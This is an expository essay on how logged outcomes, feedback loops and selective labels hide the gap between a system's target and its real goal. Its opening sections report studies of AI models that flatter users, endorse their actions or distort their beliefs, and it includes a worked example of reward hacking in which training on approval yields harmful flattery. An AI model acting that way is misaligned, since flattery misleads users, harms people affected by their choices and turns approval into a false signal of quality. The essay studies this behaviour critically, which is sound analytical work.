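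In another experiment, 804 people read replies about invented disputes in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. The effects on their judgments were larger, and rated quality again rose by 9%. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. It also reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

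The experiments measured what participants intended to do after one conversation, not what they did. In the participants' own conflicts, nobody could check who was at fault, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault. The disputes with a community verdict are better evidence of harm on this point, although participants there were judging someone else's behaviour.

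Records of ordinary use provide similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

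This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because people who seek constant reassurance may rate every reply generously. The classifiers also sometimes made mistakes, and the comparison measures potential harm, which is more common than actual harm. But the researchers found some users who had been harmed, and what those users said shows why the timing of a rating matters. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately, so a thumbs-up for the draft would have come before the regret. In another group of about 50, people acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

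### When approval is good evidence

Approval is usually some evidence of benefit. People know whether a reply answered their question, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated. They also found that a 10-point rise in the share of a new user's first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. A developer who ignored user feedback would have to rely on paid raters, who can be wrong about what users need.

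Economic theory supports a version of this argument. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that training on human feedback raises welfare if the objective is stable and matches true quality. If the learned reward is misaligned with quality, the same training can amplify the error, to a degree that depends partly on how strongly developers optimize for that reward.

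The standard method maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation.

In this invented example, a model starts with 30% poor replies, 69% good ones and 1% harmful flattery. Users approve of these 20%, 60% and 80% of the time, and their true benefits are 0, 1 and −1. Across the starting replies, approval and benefit have a correlation of 0.86, which would reassure most developers. Training on approval then has these effects:

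| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Share of harmful flattery | Approval | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1% | 48% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 4% | 59% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 44% | 69% | 0.12 |
| 40 | 98% | 80% | −0.95 |

Light training on approval helps because it mostly replaces poor replies with good ones. Stronger training then replaces good replies with flattery, while approval keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which high reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation finds kinds of reply that earn high reward without being good.

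A correlation measured before training is therefore weak evidence of what will happen after it. Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's predictions and the rates at which ten earlier models received hearts. This is strong evidence that the reward model can predict hearts, but none of those ten models had been directly trained to get them.

Approval is also poor evidence when users can't see what they are rating. The simulated customers in Williams and colleagues' booking setting approved of bookings that had never gone through. Meta's reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, although people tend to give hearts to factual answers they believe are correct. A developer may need little evidence beyond approval when a traveller asks how to pack a suitcase, but the airline's records are far better evidence when the traveller asks whether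 a flight is booked.

Even a user who sees everything may not be the person harmed. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, some of the harm could fall on the friend or relative who never got an apology and who doesn't rate the reply.

When the harm to the user appears later, asking for another rating then can help. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating could show that people regretted sending a drafted message. But if developers use that rating as a reward, they also lengthen the period over which changing the user can increase the reward, as in the advice app that learned to flatter. The people who still believed their conspiracy theories might have given Claude a good rating weeks later, because the conversations had changed the beliefs they would use to judge it.

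## Why ordinary checks fail to reveal the mismatch

Repayments, police incidents, deaths, clicks and ratings are very different kinds of data, but the checks that organisations run on them have a weakness in common. Better record-keeping would not remove it, because it follows from a short argument:

1. For each case, the log contains the outcome of the action people took and no outcome for any action they did not take.
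2. Two possible worlds can therefore differ in what the other actions would have led to and still produce the same log.
3. Any statistic that an analyst computes from the log depends only on what is in it, so it has the same value in both worlds.
4. Whether the decision rule serves the intended goal can depend on what the other actions would have led to.

If the rule serves the goal in one of these worlds and harms it in the other, the organisation cannot tell from any statistic in the log which world it is in. It can find out only by making different decisions, which adds outcomes the log lacked, or by measuring something else that differs between the worlds.

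In symbols, the probability of seeing a case with features x, action a and outcome y in the log is

P(x, a, y) = P(x) · π(a | x) · P(y | x, a)

Here π(a | x) is the propensity, the probability that the decision rule takes action a for a case with features x. If it is zero, the product is zero whatever the last factor is, so the log provides no information about that factor. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves a version of this result and adds that more samples from the same policy don't help. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) traces the point back at least to Donald Rubin, who recognised in 1977 that without substantial overlap between treated and untreated groups, estimating the effect of a treatment requires extra assumptions.

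### Two worlds with one log

An imaginary employment office has 100 places on a training course and 200 jobseekers. Its model predicts each person's chance of finding work within six months, and the office gives the places to the 100 people with the highest scores. The table shows how many in each group of 100 would find work.

| Group | Course? | Find work, world 1 | Find work, world 2 | In the log? |
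|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | Yes | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Low scores | No | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| High scores | No | 65 | 40 | No |
| Low scores | Yes | 60 | 30 | No |

In both worlds the model predicts 70% and 30%, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.70. But in world 1 the course adds only five jobs among people with high scores and would add 30 among people with low scores. Moving the places to the low scorers would raise the total from 100 jobs to 125. In world 2 the same move would cut the total to 70. The office can collect this log for ten years without learning whether its rule is the best one or close to the worst.

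Making different decisions would settle this, but it can't expose every mismatch. Suppose most of the jobs people find could either last or end within weeks. If the office records only whether someone found work, it can't tell which is happening, no matter who gets the course. It would need to measure something new, such as employment a year later.

The argument works only if both worlds are credible, and an analyst can sometimes rule one out by assumption. For example, if the course added the same number of jobs in every group, world 1 would be impossible. The analyst can't check that assumption from the log, so the conclusion would depend on outside knowledge.

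The gap is also often a matter of degree. If the office occasionally gives the course to people with low scores, the log contains a little evidence about them, and analysts can measure how much. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested several such measures, which need only the logged actions and their propensities. Across 540 test settings, their correlations with the actual error of an evaluation were between 0.35 and 0.42 in absolute value. Analysts can therefore get some warning that a log is a poor guide to a new policy, even though they can't recover the missing outcomes from it.

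### Beliefs that never meet contrary evidence

Game theorists call this trap a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which every player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the equilibrium but can still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. An employment office in world 1 that believes the course is useless for low scorers will never offer it to them, so nothing it observes will contradict the belief.

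*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example in which data that cover both policies still mislead. An international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Now and then one country refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other. The agency's economists record a welfare of 0 without a monopoly and an average of 3.3 with one, so they recommend monopolies. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both, and welfare would be 4 in each. The records include many cases in which one country refused but none in which both did, so they don't show what would happen if both refused.

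Self-confirming equilibrium concerns beliefs that players have too little evidence to correct. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends it to players whose model of the world leaves out the truth. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player still does what is best given their beliefs, and believes whichever of the possibilities they consider best fits the data, even if none is true. The player's own actions help generate the data, so they affect which possibility fits best.

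In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises each student after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are unrelated and feedback has no effect, but the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the feedback. Students who did very well usually do worse the next time, and students who did badly usually do better, so praise seems to harm and criticism seems to help. The instructor also incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback, which rises with the size of the lie. If that penalty is 1.81 for each standard deviation between the performance and the average, the instructor ends up criticising everyone who is less than one standard deviation above average, or 84% of students. On average, performance then falls by 1.5 standard deviations after praise and rises by 0.3 after criticism, which fits the instructor's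 beliefs.

This instructor takes both actions all the time, and the records contain evidence of the mistake, since a plot of second performances against first ones would show no relationship. But the instructor's model cannot represent that lack of relationship. The instructor therefore needs a new model, rather than the new data that the employment office needs. The airline that kept cutting its protected seats had the same problem as the instructor, because its model left out customers who would pay either fare. Esponda and Pouzo point out that when a model is wrong in this way, false beliefs can survive even persistent experimentation.

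In both kinds of equilibrium, players know what they want but have false beliefs about the world. With a deployed system, the belief that matters is the organisation's assumption that better predictions of the specified objective will bring it closer to its goal.

### What each check compares

Organisations rarely rely on a single accuracy figure. The table sets out six standard checks.

| Check | What it compares | Errors it catches | Mismatch that passes |
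|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Predictions with logged outcomes that developers kept out of training | Overfitting, many coding faults | The target is wrong, or the logged cases differ from the rest |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities with logged frequencies | Estimates that are too high or too low | Predictions come true because of the actions they led to |
| Drift monitoring | Recent data or accuracy with an earlier period | Changes in population, data or practice | The mismatch was there from the start, or the loop has settled |
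| A/B test | Measured results of randomly assigned versions | Versions that do worse on the chosen measure | The chosen measure differs from the goal |
| Fairness audit | Errors or calibration in different groups | Unequal accuracy on the recorded outcome | The proxy means different things in different groups |
| Human review | Outputs with reviewers' judgments | Visible mistakes, missing context | The harm lies outside the file, or reviewers share the error |

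Testing on held-out data can reveal whether a model has memorised its training cases. But the held-out cases come from the same log, and Fybish and Susnjak note that earlier predictions can shape both validation and training data.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how misleading such a test can be. They trained three models on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients in an American emergency department. The models predicted whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Doctors decide on these treatments only after an invasive test called catheterisation. Among patients who had that test, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUCs for serious cardiac events in the next 30 days were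 between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 50 of them have a disease that an ECG can't detect. Doctors test 45 of the 50 because of their symptoms, and 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 they test, 32% have the disease, compared with 0.6% of the 860 they don't. Now suppose that 20% of patients with an abnormal ECG are ill, and doctors test nearly all of them. A model trained on tested patients will learn to associate a normal ECG with higher risk than an abnormal one, and held-out data from tested patients will show the same pattern.

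The two AUC ranges are for different outcomes, so the whole drop can't be attributed to selection. But the choice of target made a large difference even when the outcome was the same. A model trained on a type of heart attack that usually shows on an ECG had an AUC of 0.709 among the untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. In the researchers' simulations, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs alone did not prevent the reversal. Preventing it required reweighting by the true probability of testing, which depended partly on information the model never received.

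Good calibration is often hard to interpret, as in the medical examples. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a school's warnings about likely dropouts should be self-defeating if they work. If the warnings keep coming true, they may be accurate about pupils whom nobody managed to help.

### Drift alarms and A/B tests

Drift monitoring detects change, which is useful when something has broken. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. In that model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader population. For the kind of patients it was originally used on, the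 number was 22.

The other model predicted readmission, and in its last year of monitoring the ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to fall. Davis and colleagues say this could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less well calibrated. A hospital couldn't tell which from the ratio alone. It would also need to know what its staff had done differently.

A stable chart can be even harder to interpret, because a target that was wrong from the first day is part of the baseline. Many hospitals may have no chart. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reports of clinical models in use and found that few described any ongoing monitoring.

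A/B tests are stronger than the other checks in the table because they change what people receive and assign the versions at random. They can reveal a mismatch if they measure an outcome close to the goal. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Graduation is much closer to what a university wants than the accuracy of its dropout predictions. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update also used random assignment, but it measured users' approval rather than an outcome close to the goal.

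Tests can also find no effect because people ignore the system. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that randomly gave caseworkers a tool recommending the employment programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. That is the right target for the imaginary employment office, but the caseworkers largely disregarded the advice. Similarly, in a before-and-after study in the review by Amusa and colleagues, nurses ignored 86% of the alerts from a warning system, which had no detected effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Results like these show how the system performed as people used it, but not whether its target was right.

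### Fairness audits and reviewers

A fairness audit can miss flaws in the recorded outcome it relies on. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for patients' needs passed an early audit because its cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. If it predicted costs of $5,000 for one patient from each group, and each did cost $5,000, the audit would find no error. Yet the Black patient would probably be sicker, because barriers to care meant that Black patients cost less at the same level of need. Researchers found the disparity only when they replaced cost with more direct measures of health.

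Audits catch real faults. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to assess defendants' risk. Overall accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but when the score was wrong, it was more often too high for Black defendants. An audit that compared only overall accuracy would have missed this. But even an audit that compares types of error can't distinguish differences in offending from differences in policing if it uses re-arrest as its outcome, and it has no comparable outcome for people whom judges kept in jail.

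Human reviewers can know things the data leave out, as the council staff in Bristol did. Davis and colleagues note that clinicians may recognise that a tool is failing before performance monitoring detects it, or realise that an accurate tool has stopped being useful. But a reviewer usually sees only the case file, not what would have happened under a different decision. A loan officer can check that a model read an application correctly, but not whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. Seeing the system's answer first can also distort a reviewer's judgment. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms.

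Some organisations now give part of the reviewing to AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. These judges may miss omissions, such as an AI-written medical note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, across eight designs, AI judges were good at spotting added or altered content but little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. If developers keep whichever version of a system scores highest, they may create a new feedback loop that selects for omissions while the scores improve.

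If unsafe notes are rare, a judge can pass every one of them and still agree with clinicians about most notes, so high agreement doesn't show that the judge catches unsafe notes.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

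This provision covers contaminated data but not the choice of target. A hiring firm could keep its model's past choices from distorting the training data and still train the model to predict ratings that have little to do with good work. The wording also doesn't clearly apply to a model that never changes but whose outputs shape the records people use to judge it.

Article 72 adds a duty of post-market monitoring, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that promises to predict supervisors' ratings can therefore show good performance with an accuracy figure, while one that promises to find people who will do the job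 well needs more evidence. The Act also requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so evidence of harm matters in both cases. But it doesn't generally require them to find out how rejected applicants would have fared.

These duties are not yet in force because an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

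The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical models as devices. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), the FDA's guidelines for medical software emphasise prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, but hospitals often rely on sporadic manual checks of average performance, which can hide a decline in one group of patients.

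The FDA's 2024 guidance on planned changes lets a manufacturer submit a description of future modifications, a protocol for testing them and an assessment of their effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Fixing the test in advance prevents a team from choosing its criteria after seeing the results. But if the test cases come from a log that the deployed model has shaped, an update can meet every criterion by predicting the consequences of its predecessor's mistakes. The guidance is a set of recommendations, with no general requirement that each update improve patient outcomes. Both the European and the American rules therefore allow evidence beyond predictive performance but don't consistently require it.

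### Can several weak checks add up?

A defender of ordinary practice could accept all this and reply that nobody relies on one check. If five independent checks each have a 30% chance of exposing a mismatch, the chance that at least one exposes it is 83%. Liu and colleagues endorse a version of this idea. They see some evidence that an evaluation of a court's risk score is valid if it reaches the same conclusion whether it measures re-arrest or failure to appear in court.

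The reply works only if the checks can fail separately. Any combination of statistics from one log is itself a statistic from that log, so the two-worlds argument applies to the combination too. Checks from different sources can also share errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of answers about children's health in which panels of AI judges agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

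Combining checks is more promising when one of them measures something new. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a ranking system that was meant to surface useful content but learned to favor content that drew easy clicks. Click rates rose and the AUC stayed stable, while retention and users' trust declined. The operators noticed the problem after several weeks, when they combined a dip in retention, internal reviews, content audits and an analysis showing that heavily clicked items had little long-term value. Pandey, an independent researcher, doesn't name the system or publish its data, so the case is anecdotal, but it is a plausible account of how several weak signals can together reveal a wrong objective.

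A sudden change of policy can also expose a mismatch. If the employment office lost its funding and cancelled the course, 65 of the high scorers would find work in world 1 and 40 in world 2. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why the change needs to be large. In its basic model, when a forecast fitted to data from an old system is used under a new one, the extra squared error grows with the square of the difference between the two systems' predictions. Suppose each extra mark that a school's model predicts leads teachers to raise a pupil's actual mark by 0.4, and the usual squared error is 100. If the school switches to a model whose predictions differ by 5 marks, the old forecast is off by another 2 marks and the error rises to 104, which is easy to miss. If the predictions differ by 25 marks, the error doubles. Routine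 retraining usually changes predictions only a little, so it seldom provides such a test.

Even without a sudden change, analysts can sometimes use a log to separate the effect of a prediction from everything else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if the predictions are a fixed function of the recorded features, but they identify three exceptions: predictions that contain some randomness, predictions from a model much more complex than the real relationship between features and outcomes, and predictions that take only a few values. In the last case, two pupils with almost the same features can receive different labels, so a jump in results at the boundary points to an effect of the label. In all three cases, the organisation must have recorded its predictions, and the analysis needs further assumptions about how outcomes arise.

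Accidental changes are hard to interpret, because a budget cut often comes with a recession that would have changed employment anyway. They also expose some mistakes much more readily than others. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a dictator who takes all of the peasants' corn in wartime but only a quarter of it in peacetime. An economist sees that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes one, and recommends high taxes all the time. The peasants stop planting and revenue falls to zero, which makes the mistake obvious. A false belief that leads to a new policy tends to be exposed like this, but a false belief that a policy would fail goes untested because nobody tries the policy. An employment office that wrongly considers some jobseekers beyond help therefore has no reason of its own to make the change that would correct its belief.

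## Varying decisions to recover the missing outcomes

An employment office that wrongly considers some jobseekers beyond help can discover its mistake by offering a few of them the course anyway. This is called exploration, and the waiter could have used it to find out whether he could judge his diners.

A lender can explore by approving a random few of the applicants below its cut-off, and a police force can send some patrols to randomly chosen boxes. Approving a rejected applicant shows whether that person repays. A hospital can answer a broader question, whether patients do better when doctors see a model's predictions, by hiding the predictions for a random share of patients. At the radiotherapy centre, the model's AUC had risen, but in such a trial 50% of the patients treated without the model would have lived for six months, compared with 35% of those treated with it. With 200 patients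 in each group, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The cases have to be chosen at random. If loan officers choose which rejected applicants to approve, they will favour people who reassure them in ways the records don't show, and those people's repayments will be a poor guide to whether the other rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Weighting the cases that chance let through

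Exploration leaves an unbalanced log, because the lender still approves far more people above the cut-off than below it. Analysts correct for this with the inverse propensity estimator, which predicts the average outcome under a new decision rule from a log that an old rule produced:

V = (1/n) · Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · yᵢ

The sum runs over the n cases in the log. For each case, π is the propensity of the logged action under the old rule, and π_new is its propensity under the new one. If the new rule is to approve everyone, each approved applicant has a weight of 1/π and each rejected applicant has a weight of 0, so the missing outcomes don't affect the sum. An applicant with a one-in-four chance of approval has a recorded outcome only a quarter of the time, but that outcome is weighted by four, so the applicant counts once on average.

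Suppose 12 people apply for a loan. The lender approves the four who score above the cut-off and gives each of the other eight a one-in-four chance of approval.

| Applicants | Propensity of approval | Approved | Defaults | Weight of each | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 above the cut-off | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 below the cut-off | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the six borrowers defaulted, or 33%. The weighted estimate for all 12 applicants is 5/12, or 42%.

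With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on luck. If both of the low-scoring borrowers had repaid, it would be 8%, and if both had defaulted, it would be 75%. If the lender had approved three low-scoring borrowers and all three had defaulted, it would be 108%. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% but introduces a small bias.

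Suppose the lender instead uses a strict cut-off, so the eight low scorers have a propensity of zero. Their weight would be 1/0, but the calculation never uses it because none of them is among the borrowers. The result is 1/12, or 8%, as if all eight would have repaid. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 1/4, or 25%, as if the eight would have defaulted at the same rate as the four borrowers. Both figures look plausible, so an analyst who doesn't check the propensities could easily miss the problem.

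Very small propensities cause a milder version of the same problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) explains that propensity weighting requires every propensity to lie between some minimum η and 1 − η, and that its variance can grow as 1/(η(1 − η)). That expression is 4 when η is 0.5, about 11 when it is 0.1 and about 101 when it is 0.01. The paper warns that medical testing often comes close to a strict cut-off, because a patient either has the symptoms that warrant a test or doesn't.

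The paper is about records that count untested patients as healthy. If 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a heart condition, and doctors test a random half of the men but only a random quarter of the women, the records would show ten ill men and five ill women. Weighting the men's cases by 2 and the women's by 4 restores the 20 in each group.

This works because the doctors in the example test at random. Doctors in a real hospital might test the women who look most unwell and find ten cases instead of five. If the records don't show how unwell each woman looked, the analyst would still use a weight of 4 and estimate that 40 women are ill, twice the true number. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail with selective labels even when no relevant factor is hidden. With a lottery, the organisation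 doesn't have to estimate the propensities because it sets them itself.

### What a lending experiment costs

Suppose a lender wants to know what share of its rejected applicants would default. It expects a figure near 10% and wants to be within 3 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of random approvals is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected rate and m is the margin of error. This gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 loans, of which about 38 would default. If the lender loses €1,000 on each default, those defaults cost it €38,000.

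As with the waiter, the experiment loses money overall only if the existing rule was right to reject these borrowers. If the lender also earns €200 on each repaid loan, like the imaginary bank in the lending section, the other 346 borrowers bring in €69,200 and the experiment makes a profit of €31,200. With these figures, a group of borrowers is profitable if fewer than 16.7% of them default, so the lender should have been approving these people all along. If 30% of them defaulted instead, the same 384 loans would produce about 115 defaults and lose €61,200.

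A lender can weigh that risk against what it could learn. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the rate is 10% and a three-in-four chance that it is 30%. It then expects to lose €100 on each loan, or €38,400 over the whole experiment, so without the experiment it would turn down each of these applicants. But if the rate turns out to be 10%, it can lend to similar people in future at an average profit of €80 each. A one-in-four chance of that profit is worth €20 per future applicant, so the experiment pays for itself on average if the lender expects more than 1,920 such applicants.

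Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take about 1,537 loans instead of 384. The 384 loans give only one average for everyone the lender rejects. An equally precise figure for each of ten score bands would take roughly ten times as many. The lender can reduce its losses on these loans by approving more people just below the cut-off and fewer far below it, provided that it records each applicant's propensity and never sets it to zero.

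The employment office could run a less harmful test because it has a fixed number of places to give out. Suppose that in each of five rounds it moves ten of its 100 places from randomly chosen high scorers to randomly chosen low scorers. In world 2, where the course helps only the high scorers, about 15 fewer people find jobs over the whole experiment. In world 1, about 12 more people do, and the office learns how to get 25 more people into work in every later round. About 30 of the 50 low scorers who took the course would find work in world 1, compared with about 15 in world 2, so the office could probably tell which world it was in.

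### Lenient and strict judges

Some organisations already have varied decisions in their records because their staff disagree. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey reported that the most severe trial judge they studied imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to him, while the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. Some defendants the severe judge imprisoned might have gone free under the lenient one, so the lenient judge's records contain outcomes that the severe judge's records lack.

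Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in 2017 to compare a model with human judges on bail decisions. Their method, called contraction, goes as follows:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Use the model to rank the defendants whom the judge released, from riskiest to safest.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left matches a stricter judge's release rate.
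4. Count how many of the remaining defendants missed their court date, and compare that with the stricter judge's own record.

Suppose each judge hears 100 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 do. From the lenient judge's 90, the analyst removes the 20 with the highest risk predicted by the model, 10 of whom had missed court. Of the remaining 70, 8 missed court, so the model appears to do slightly better than the strict judge. The analyst didn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. With only 100 cases per judge, though, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

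Contraction can't assess a policy that releases more than 90 people in 100, because no judge has tried one. It can also make the model look better than it is, because it never lets the model release the ten people the lenient judge jailed, perhaps because of how they behaved in court. Without that restriction, the model might rate five of those ten as safe and release them in place of five others. If all five missed court and the people they replaced would not have, the model's total would be 13, which is worse than the strict judge's ten. Contraction is therefore more reliable when the model and the lenient judge mostly agree on whom to jail.

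Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Contraction alone could not produce those figures, because the simulations also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) summarises the more modest contraction result as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

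### Judges as an instrumental variable

Chen, Li and Mao treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, one that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires that judges differ in whom they release, that their assignment be unrelated to defendants' hidden characteristics and likely behaviour, and that the judge affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release or jail.

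Even when all three hold, the records usually give only a range. Of the lenient judge's 100 defendants, 18 missed court and 10 were in jail, so between 18% and 28% would have missed court if the judge had released everyone. The strict judge's records give a range of 10% to 40%. Since both judges hear comparable defendants, the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 18% to 28%.

The strict judge adds nothing here, but if that judge had released a different 70 people, 22 of whom missed court, the lower limit would have risen to 22%. A judge who chooses badly can therefore be more useful to an analyst than one who chooses well, because the bad choices reveal outcomes missing from other judges' records.

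To get a single figure, an analyst can divide the difference in missed court dates by the difference in releases. In the original example this gives (18 − 10) / (90 − 70), or 40%, but the rate among all defendants can't exceed 28%. The estimate is too high because the formula treats the extra people the lenient judge releases as typical of all defendants, when they are borderline cases whom the strict judge jailed for being risky.

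Chen and colleagues prove that the single figure is right only under a further assumption about hidden information. The assumption holds if the records contain everything that predicts the outcome, if the hidden factors that influence judges are unrelated to those that influence defendants, or if all judges respond to hidden information in the same way, each adding the same amount to the chance of release. They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings and prefer the range.

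They tested both methods on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of everyone the simulated officers rejected. The more hidden information influenced the officers, the more both methods gained over training on approved applicants alone. Propensity weighting on the recorded features did about as badly as no correction. The method based on ranges did better than the one based on a single figure, even when the single-figure method's assumption held, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate. As in other simulations of this kind, a real lender had already approved every applicant in the data.

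These conditions can fail in practice. If a bank gives its hardest applications to its most experienced officers, the officers no longer see comparable applicants. If a lenient officer also calls borrowers who fall behind, that officer affects repayment as well as approval. And if the bank makes all its officers follow one scorecard, their decisions stop differing. Deploying a model can therefore remove the variation an analyst needs to check it, unless the bank lets officers override the model and records when they do.

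None of this helps with people whom every decision-maker rejects. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest recording such cases as negative, assuming that experts who consistently agree are right. That may be reasonable where the experts could learn from their mistakes. But with comatose patients, any pessimism that doctors share would be built into the training data.

### Logged predictions as inputs

When a prediction changes the outcome, an analyst also needs to know what would have happened after a different prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose training a second model on the old log, with the first model's prediction as an additional input. The second model estimates the outcome for a person with given features who receives a given prediction, so developers can use it to test a new model's predictions before deploying the new model.

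Suppose a pupil's mark equals an ability score plus 0.4 times the predicted mark, and the old model always predicts the ability score. A pupil with an ability score of 50 gets a prediction of 50 and a mark of 70. Every mark in this log is 1.4 times both the ability score and the prediction, so the second model can't learn their separate effects from it. If a new model predicts 60 for the same pupil, the true mark will be 74. A second model that uses only the prediction will forecast 84, while one that uses only the ability score will forecast 70. In simulations based on US census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that adding the prediction as an input made forecasts worse in this situation.

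Adding random noise to the old model's predictions solves the problem, and even small amounts were enough in the simulations. If the model had sometimes predicted 45 or 55 for pupils with an ability score of 50, an analyst could tell from the log that each extra predicted mark adds 0.4 to the real mark. Strictly, the result covers only predictions the old model had some chance of making, so a log in which predictions vary by five marks is weak evidence about a new model whose predictions differ from the old model's by 30.

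Without randomness, the method depends on assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Suppose the old model's predictions follow a curve, and the analyst assumes that ability affects marks in a straight line. Any curve in the marks must then come from the predictions, and its size shows how strongly the predictions affect marks. But if ability also has a curved effect, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else, which fails if teachers who give more time to one pupil have less for the others.

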